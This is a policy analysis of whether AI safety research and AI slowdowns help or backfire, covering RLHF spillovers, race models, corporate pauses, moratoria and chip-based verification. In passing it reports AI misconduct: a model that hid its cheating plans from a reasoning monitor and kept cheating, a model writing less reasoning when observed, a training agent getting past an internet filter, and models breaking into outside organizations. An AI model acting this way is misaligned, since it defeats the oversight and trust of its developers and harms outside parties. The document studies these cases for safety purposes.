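The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried the method on video games and simulated robots in 2017. They hoped it would let people teach AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula.

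Safety research can produce gains in capability, called spillovers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) appears to have produced a large one. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF on its language model GPT-3. Its raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

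Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems until they had a basic solution working. He also thought RLHF added little to companies' income at the time, because training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, holding RLHF back might have slowed progress for a while, but people would have underestimated AI for longer, and the change would have been more abrupt once they realized what it could do. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF was progress on alignment.

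Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments because he thought ChatGPT's success had brought a great deal of investment into AI. Two years later, Stephen Casper, who studies safeguards for AI systems, was also unconvinced, and in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* he gave Christiano's 2017 paper as an example of alignment work that had turned out "doubtfully net-positive for safety at best". The dispute is mostly about how soon chatbots would have become popular without RLHF, which nobody can measure.

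Safety research can raise the risk if it also brings dangerous AI forward, because even a small speed-up takes away a lot of research time. If 300 people work on alignment and dangerous AI arrives a month sooner, they lose 25 person-years of research. A ten-person-year project with that side effect does net harm unless its results are worth at least two and a half times as much as the same amount of ordinary alignment work.

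Most projects can't have an effect that large. Take the older count of 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 capability researchers, and suppose each alignment researcher advanced capabilities as much as a capability researcher does. Over ten years, their work would make AI arrive about 11 days early. The field would lose nine person-years of alignment work to the earlier arrival, after gaining 3,000 over the decade. The danger comes from the rare method that is far more useful to the industry than an average researcher's output, and RLHF may have been one.

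In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem, that scores on safety tests may rise simply because models are becoming more capable. They gave 26 chat models ordinary ability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Using a statistical method called principal component analysis, they combined the results into one capability score per model, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

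| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on scalable oversight | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
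| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first four safety tests tracked general capability about as closely as another ability test would. Where the figure is negative, more capable models behaved worse. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which tests would be independent of capability, and recommended that makers of new safety tests report the correlation.

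"Safetywashing" means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. A high correlation between capability and safety test scores is evidence that this could happen. It doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, but it suggests that capability raises safety scores. If so, a donor who pays researchers to raise those scores is funding gains the industry would have produced anyway, which is wasteful but not dangerous. The figures also come from models such as Llama 3 70B, which are much weaker than today's.

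Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment with automated researchers is more useful to a funder because they compared each model before and after safety training. They checked whether general abilities had been damaged, but a funder worried about spillovers would also want to know whether any had improved. Sycophancy was among the faults they reduced, and it had grown worse with capability in the 2024 study, so scaling alone probably would not have reduced it.

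The spillover objection is therefore fairly weak against work on such tendencies. It is also fairly weak against tests for dangerous abilities and methods for containing a model, since neither does much to make a model more useful. The objection applies most to research that makes models follow instructions more usefully, which companies already have a commercial reason to fund. Spillovers weaken the commenter's premise for that kind of work, but they are a poor argument against safety funding in general.

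### When safety makes rivals bolder

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risk smaller. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, and an AI company with a more reliable training method may release a more powerful model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes this from moral hazard, where people take risks because somebody else will bear the harm.

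Economists and political scientists study the effect with models of races. One of the earliest, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gives up some speed for safety, the fastest team wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

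If two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level, up to a maximum of 1, is

lead ÷ enmity

because if it took any more care, the other team could overtake it by taking less, and would want to. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Now suppose a discovery halves the speed that a team must give up for each unit of safety. The leader can afford twice as much, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. Cheaper safety helps in this model because the teams are all building the same thing and can't respond by building something more dangerous.

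In a preliminary draft paper, Stafford and his co-authors model states competing for military advantage. Each state can deploy either the most powerful version of a technology or a weaker one that it understands better. A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how safety research can backfire when competitors have this choice.

Two rivals each choose between a cautious system, with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a powerful one, with a 20 per cent chance. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If both choose the same kind, each is equally likely to win. If they choose different kinds, the powerful system wins. A catastrophe deducts 100 points from each rival, and losing the race deducts 30 from the loser.

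1. If both are cautious, each can expect to lose 16.7 points. The risk of catastrophe accounts for 2, and the chance of being beaten for 14.7.
2. A rival that switched to the powerful system would be sure to beat the other, but would lose 20 points on average through catastrophe. As long as each expects the other to hold back, neither switches, and the total risk is 2 per cent.
3. Safety researchers halve the danger of the powerful system to 10 per cent. Switching now costs only 10 points, so each rival wants to do it.
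4. Once one has switched, the other expects to lose 37 points by staying cautious and 23.5 by following, so it follows. The total risk is now 10 per cent, five times what it was before the research.

Let c be the danger of the cautious system and e the cost of losing as a share of the cost of a catastrophe. Rivals start using the powerful system when its danger falls below

c + (1 − c) × e ÷ 2

which is 16.7 per cent here. Research raises the total risk if it brings the powerful system's danger from above this threshold to below it, but not as far down as c. An improvement from 20 per cent to 1 per cent would be good for everyone, and so would one from 15 per cent to 5, because the rivals would already be using the powerful system at 15.

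If the penalty for losing is 60 points instead of 30, the threshold rises to 31.4 per cent. The rivals then use the powerful system from the start, so research that halves its danger halves the total risk. Bitter rivalry is bad for safety overall, but it makes safety research less likely to backfire, because rivals who are already reckless can't become much less cautious.

Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern in their fuller model, where states learn over time and one starts behind the other. With an enmity of 0.3, the less advanced state holds back if each attempt to use its most powerful AI has more than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, the leader holds back too, at least until the other state catches up. Safety work that lowers the danger from just above either level to just below it therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster.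 At higher enmity, the peak in total risk is higher and occurs at a greater level of danger. These results assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour open to them.

One suggestion is that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the danger, or make a weaker technology safe so that states use it instead of a stronger one. Both ideas are hard to apply to AI, because nobody knows the danger of a frontier system to within a few percentage points, let alone the level of danger at which a company would change its mind.

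OpenAI released Astra despite its testers' doubts. A company that does this is already using the powerful system, so better safety methods would probably reduce the total risk. It is more of a worry that safety research will lead a company to take more risk when the company is holding a model back because of a known fault and a partial repair would be enough to get it released.

Funding can have a similar effect to a new safety method. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. They ask what happens when computing power gets cheaper. With identical developers, a lower price makes a disaster more likely if

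θ > α ÷ β

where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with the computing power spent on each, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises.

For example, suppose α and β are both 1/2, and a developer with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1/2, that chance falls to about 8.5 per cent. If θ is 2, it rises to about 13.6 per cent, even though the developer's safety spending has doubled.

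Donors who give a company chips for safety research could raise the risk by accident, since the company can then use more of its own chips for capability. Giving money to the most responsible company can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues found that helping a developer who takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually makes a disaster less likely, but helping one who is only somewhat more careful often makes it more likely. A very large subsidy to a single developer is safe in their model, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. They checked these results by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them. They also varied the price of computing power, which is used for capability as well as safety, so the model does not directly test the effect of cheaper safety methods.

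More risk-taking can also exactly cancel a safety gain. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive race model with a scenario in which companies' systems are just as risky several years after a safety breakthrough as they were before it. But a model can show only that such an outcome is possible. *Notes on risk compensation* presents the logic without claiming that it applies in any particular field, and warns that a model containing only risk compensation isn't realistic.

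Some safety work makes rival developers more careful. A test that reveals an unnoticed danger raises their estimate of the risk and gives them a reason to hold back. A method that removes nearly all of the danger is also safe to share. Risk compensation therefore weakens the commenter's premise mainly when safety work partly fixes a system that developers would otherwise not release, and it is a fairly weak objection when they would release the system anyway.

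### Faults that serve as warnings

A household robot that sometimes injured children would not sell, and its failures would alarm the public and regulators. If engineers removed every fault that showed up in ordinary homes, the company could sell the robot and use the income to build a more capable one. But the engineers might not have fixed the underlying cause, and the faults could then reappear in a machine too powerful to switch off.

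This is most worrying if dangerous behaviour appears suddenly, for example once a system can recognize when people are testing it. If it appears gradually, engineers who repair small faults also learn something about the larger ones, and each repair probably makes later systems a little safer.

Repairs can also make tests less informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model has dangerous goals. A model with such goals would misbehave in testing half the time, and a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance of dangerous goals falls to about 12 per cent. But if the developer has already trained the model to behave well in tests of this sort, so that either kind would misbehave only 5 per cent of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 20 per cent. A developer who overlooks this will still put it at 12 per cent and underestimate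 the risk.

In an experiment reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and often kept cheating. Astra tended to write down less of its reasoning when it knew someone was reading, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments.

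However, companies would repair visible faults to please their customers even without donations to safety research, so stopping those donations would preserve few warnings. Leaving faults in place would also mean letting people get hurt in the hope that somebody learns the right lesson, and OpenAI's release of Astra shows how easily a company can proceed despite a warning. And years of safety work did not prevent a warning as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face.

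Much safety research also produces warnings. Researchers test models for deception, look inside them for signs of hidden goals, and deliberately train flawed models to see whether the usual repairs work. Developers can keep their tests informative by setting some aside and never training on them, as Chen and colleagues did with one of their benchmarks. The objection is a good reason to fund detection before repair and to make companies report the faults they fix, but it only slightly weakens the premise as a whole.

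### Whom aligned AI would serve

In June 2026 Shapira interviewed Casper, who was about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard. Casper supports a pause and would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with "their creators' goals", which is nearly the opposite of the commenter's position. Shapira, who thinks companies' alignment teams do too little, begged him not to add this to the list of problems.

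Casper thought that better alignment could bring powerful AI sooner and make deliberate misuse more harmful. In his 2025 essay, he argued that alignment is enough for safety only if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible, and if AI's effects on society as a whole don't cause a catastrophe. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which reliably produces electricity or destroys cities, depending on what its users want. The continuing danger of nuclear war comes from institutions, not from a technical fault. Casper put the chance of doom at 5 to 10 per cent. He was less worried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI while the public becomes weak and dependent.

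A simple formula shows what his argument needs. Let p be the chance that AI escapes control because of its goals, and m the chance that the people in charge of a controllable AI use it to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is

p + (1 − p) × m

If p is 20 per cent and m is 30 per cent, the total is 44 per cent. Alignment research that halves p lowers the total to 37 per cent, even if the controllers are no more trustworthy. So bad controllers make alignment less valuable but don't make it harmful. For the total to rise, the research would also have to push m above about 38 per cent, for instance by giving reckless people a tool that is easier to control.

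For someone who thinks a rogue AI is unlikely, a much smaller side effect would cancel the benefit. If p is 1 per cent and m is 6 per cent, the total is about 7 per cent, which is within Casper's range. Halving p then lowers the total by only about half a percentage point, and a rise in m from 6 to 6.5 per cent would cancel that reduction. These figures are invented, but they help to explain how Casper and Shapira can both favour a pause and still disagree about alignment.

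In the discussion under the essay, Casper said he thought people were more likely than not already good enough at alignment. This is the weakest part of his case, because the break-in at Hugging Face and the doubts about Astra suggest that present methods don't work reliably even on systems well short of superintelligence. So p is probably too large for researchers to ignore.

One reader compared alignment to the containment technology in laboratories that study dangerous viruses. The reader argued that better containment is worth developing even though some laboratories take inadequate precautions. Some people should improve it and make it cheaper, while others press laboratories to use it or argue that certain experiments should not take place. Casper replied that he was not saying alignment solutions shouldn't exist, only that frontier companies and their allies gave alignment more attention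 than its usefulness justified. That position is more moderate than the one he took with Shapira, and it supports moving some money to other safety work without halting alignment research.

Another reader thought that systems much more intelligent than people would solve most coordination problems, so today's worries about institutions would soon be out of date. Casper doubted that AI would become powerful enough, and be integrated into the world in such a way, that ordinary institutions would lose control. Even if the reader is right, whoever directs the first such systems may decide which problems they solve, so the reader's argument doesn't resolve Casper's concern.

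Casper's objection applies mainly to research that makes a company's most powerful systems more obedient to the company. It hardly applies to independent testing, or to the security work that engineers from other fields could do. He still spends about half his time on technical research, trying to build safeguards that keep models anyone can download harmless even if a user retrains them on harmful material. These safeguards don't depend on a company's goodwill, but they could lead to risk compensation if developers began publishing more powerful models before the safeguards were strong enough.

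## Whether a slowdown can be made to hold

How much a year of delay would be worth is a separate question from whether anyone can achieve it. If developers evade a slowdown, or abandon it after a few weeks, it adds almost no time for research. Someone who expects that outcome should fund safety research instead, even if they think a lasting slowdown would be better.

### Why rivals keep going

Joe Carlsmith, writing for himself, not Anthropic, gives an example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it finishes first and a 60 per cent chance if its rival does, because it trusts its own safety work more. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

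To turn this into payoffs, suppose a country values survival at 100 points if it leads the world afterwards, 60 if its rival leads and 80 if they share the lead. Extinction is worth nothing, and if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. One country's expected score is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 72 | 24 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 37 |

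Each country should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is holding back or rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 37 per cent chance that its rival will. Carlsmith warns that assuming the worst of a rival can therefore be self-fulfilling.

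All of this depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. Suppose they put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent if they finish first, 10 per cent if the rival does and 1 per cent if nobody rushes:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 79 | 54 |
| Country rushes | 95 | 74.5 |

Now each country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it. Carlsmith also describes a worse case, in which one player doesn't believe in the danger and would refuse a mutual slowdown even if the other side could guarantee it.

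The tables also apply to companies, with leading the market in place of leading the world. But a government can penalize companies for rushing, and in the second table a penalty of 21 points would make holding back the best choice for both. Nobody can fine the United States or China in the same way, which is the main reason Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though he is not very hopeful about either.

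### Common rules, antitrust and liability

Carlsmith wants AI companies to prove to a neutral body that each new system is safe before they are allowed to build it. He compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Such a regulator could slow every AI company in a country while letting them keep competing and keep their methods secret from one another.

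Companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a good motive is not a reliable defence. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and that when one model fails, its developer and the others all pause the relevant work until they have adequate precautions. A lawyer could reasonably worry that the other developers' pause might violate antitrust law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

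Congress could exempt agreements of this kind from antitrust law. That would probably be enough if companies face the incentives in the first table, where each wants to hold back as long as the others do. An exemption would do little in the second, where each company gains by breaking the agreement, and it can't make an unwilling company join.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Unlike many rules, it costs careless companies more than careful ones. It works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion, a hundredth of that. It would pay nothing for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

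Representative Ro Khanna wants criminal penalties as well, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The threat of prison could deter executives whom a company fine would barely affect, but it has the same gap in the most extreme cases. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, Amodei wants companies to stay liable for failing to take reasonable care even when they comply with AI legislation, but he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation.

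### The pauses so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No leading developer paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google released its Gemini models before the end of the year.

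Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. If he is right, the letter's failure did little harm. The failure is still fairly good evidence that a public appeal doesn't stop a race when there is no penalty for ignoring it.

In 2026 companies paused some of their work after their own systems alarmed them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, following the break-in at Hugging Face. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

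Anthropic's models broke into three outside organizations during badly configured security tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. Under that wording, OpenAI could still train weaker models. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself decides when the pause ends. It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

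On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next frontier model, though no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models. Amodei promised a longer delay if the work wasn't good enough by January. Three weeks before the announcement, the company had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

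Carlsmith calls this kind of restraint "burning a lead", in which a company that is ahead uses some of its lead to work on safety and ends the slowdown before anyone overtakes it. Mathur reports that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week pause therefore uses up a significant part of a company's lead over OpenAI but little of its lead over Chinese developers. None of these pauses has lasted long enough to show what a company does when a rival is about to overtake it.

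### The calls for pacing and the refusals

In July, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI, but they were careful not to ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, gives the full text and 1,224 signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at much higher rates than these. Hardly anyone from xAI signed, which matters because a single holdout could defeat a plan to pace AI.

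In September Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down. He argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that such a group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

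His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Musk also supported the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he didn't expect research itself to slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, but this would do nothing about an accident inside a laboratory.

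President Trump refused. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is how someone in the second table would reason. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to keep China down with technological barriers and preserve an American monopoly.

China's reply is weaker evidence against an agreement than it looks. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and wanted tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy. Beijing had good reason to reject those terms even if it was worried about AI, so its reply doesn't show how it would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally.

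Later in September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls. Amodei welcomed both agreements, though neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to independent tests and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. IANS reports that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz thinks he is referring to a pause by America without China, and wants him to say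 whether he would support one that included everybody.

Other critics want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Trump has already rejected a much milder proposal.

### Earlier moratoria

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work voluntarily. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They were worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in people. The request was not legally binding, but researchers seem to have respected it. In February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety precautions that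 were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules in 1976.

The rules applied to researchers with NIH money, and companies followed them by choice. They mostly held, but in 1977 it came out that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, had used a carrier molecule before the NIH had approved it. The team destroyed the material and started again with an approved one. So even a small field with strong norms had a violation as soon as there was a valuable race to win. It probably helped most that the complete stop lasted only seven months and that everyone could see how it would end.

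The US government's pause on gain-of-function research was compulsory but narrow. From October 2014 to December 2017, the government withheld new funding from experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Like Bush's limits on stem-cell research, the pause applied to researchers who wanted federal money, and not to private or foreign laboratories. Officials later exempted about half of the projects they had stopped. They also decided that bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, partly funded by the NIH, fell outside the pause's definition, a decision that critics still dispute. The pause ended when the government introduced a review process for such experiments.

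AI Impacts, the research group that Grace helped to found, has collected cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, where people held back from a technology despite strong incentives to use it. One is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. No strong international law forbids it, but Harvard researchers gave up a small outdoor experiment after opposition from environmentalists and from the Sámi people of northern Scandinavia. A start-up called Make Sunsets broke this restraint in 2022, when it released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico then announced a ban.

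Nuclear power is another of these cases. Regulators and voters in the United States, Germany and elsewhere restricted their own electricity companies, and for decades American companies started almost no new reactors. China kept building them, but this did not undermine the restraint elsewhere, because a Chinese reactor poses little danger to Germany and gives China no power over it.

These precedents show that people can leave large benefits alone for decades, which is more than many sceptics about slowing AI allow. The main reason to be careful with them is that less was at stake if a country cheated. It gained a few scientific papers or some cheap electricity, whereas cheating on an AI agreement might bring a lasting military advantage and might kill people everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match, because there the cheating was military. Carlsmith points out that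 it had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

### Chips as a way to check and to coerce

AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because only a few companies make the chips that frontier training needs, and even fewer supply the equipment to make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, record which data centre each one goes to, and check that none has disappeared. They could also compare a data centre's power use and training records with what its owner has declared. Some of the technology for this, such as chips that report their own location, is still at an early stage.

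The United States has already used the same bottleneck to slow a rival. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon sold China slightly weaker versions that fell just inside the limits, and the government banned those a year later.

The controls have caused difficulties for Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. But the controls have not stopped China from getting AI chips. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 of Nvidia's weakened chips, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In December 2025 Trump said he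 would let Nvidia sell China a much better chip.

After four years of export controls, the best Chinese models are still only six to 12 months behind the best American ones. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, which may have gained the United States a year or almost nothing. They have certainly encouraged China to make its own chips. Any slowdown they caused was also limited to China, so the world gets no extra time if American companies use their lead to race.

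Limiting chips is easier than stopping algorithms from improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leader pauses and that rate continues, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimated halving time ranges from five to 14 months, so the project with a tenth might need between about 17 months and nearly four years. Algorithmic progress might also slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up because AI systems would be doing the research.

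To be sure nobody was secretly improving algorithms, inspectors would have to watch researchers instead of buildings. Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require frightening in itself. He thinks a large group of countries could use chips to enforce a pause for at least a few years, but doubts they could do so for decades.

He also expects trouble over how an international pause would end. An inspector who judges whether an American system is safe enough to build needs to see how it works. If some of the inspectors are Chinese, American officials will assume the methods will reach Beijing, where they could help a secret project. The same problem has already come up inside the United States. According to Mowshowitz, companies have let outside evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

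### How long a verified agreement could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long two rival countries would have reason to keep an agreement they can verify. He uses numbers to illustrate the argument, not as estimates.

In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. At first, about 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original gap, because there is less and less left to copy.

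Now both countries pause, and one considers cheating. In Gan's game, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 points, cheating successfully 3.2, and an open race 1. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race, because the other country restarts its own programme. If c is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − c) + 1 × c

which is less than 2.5 as long as c is above about 32 per cent. So inspectors don't have to catch everyone. They do have to act before the cheat has caught up, and the chance of that depends on how closely they watch and how long they have.

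The time inspectors have to catch a secret project shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves, because both countries keep adding computing power. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later goes faster. Inspectors then have to watch more closely, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 points from the agreement compared with a race, and won't pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed prices, that buys enough monitoring to discover an existing secret project at a rate of at most 0.056 per month.

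| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, it never starts. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering that the other has cheated, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months instead of 18.9. It lasts longer, for 25.5 months, if both countries also promise to do the same amount of safety research and inspectors can verify it, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

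The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's main figures, such an agreement would fail in its second year unless monitoring became much cheaper or the terms changed. The most obvious change would be to freeze the number and quality of chips as well. In Gan's model, growth in computing power shortens the time to catch up, so a freeze would stop that time from shrinking. It would also reduce the overhang when the pause ended. But it would hurt chipmakers and every business that wants more AI services, and would be harder to agree on.

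The more evenly matched the rivals are, the sooner the follower can catch up. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, no agreement is possible at the original price of monitoring, but one is possible at half that price.

Two of Gan's assumptions may not hold. First, he treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In his own simulation, though, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full three years, and the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting. If only that final level matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. Second, he assumes that a country will restart the race when it catches another cheating. If governments believed that a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, as in the more dangerous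 version of his scenario, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused, and its threat to restart would not be believable. The agreement would then work only from about month six to month ten, after safety research had made a race less dangerous.

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so his countries always want to cheat if nobody is watching. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, countries don't always want to cheat, and an agreement could last much longer with much less monitoring. Gan's dates are therefore most useful for governments that care more about winning than about the danger, which describes Washington fairly well on the evidence of 2026.

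### Rules that bind the careful most

An old objection to slowing AI is that only responsible developers will do it, so reckless ones will take the lead. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game if they wanted to. Mandatory tests have the same weakness unless a bad result has consequences. Without them, a careless company could just fill in the forms, and the rules would mostly slow companies careful enough to spend months on an honest assessment.

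Amodei's proposal partly addresses this. According to Mathur, it would let regulators block training and internal use as well as sales. A regulator with that power can make a careless company wait too, provided it can tell which company is careless. Limits on something measurable, such as the computing power used in a training run, are harder to get around than a requirement to write a good report, though they are also cruder.

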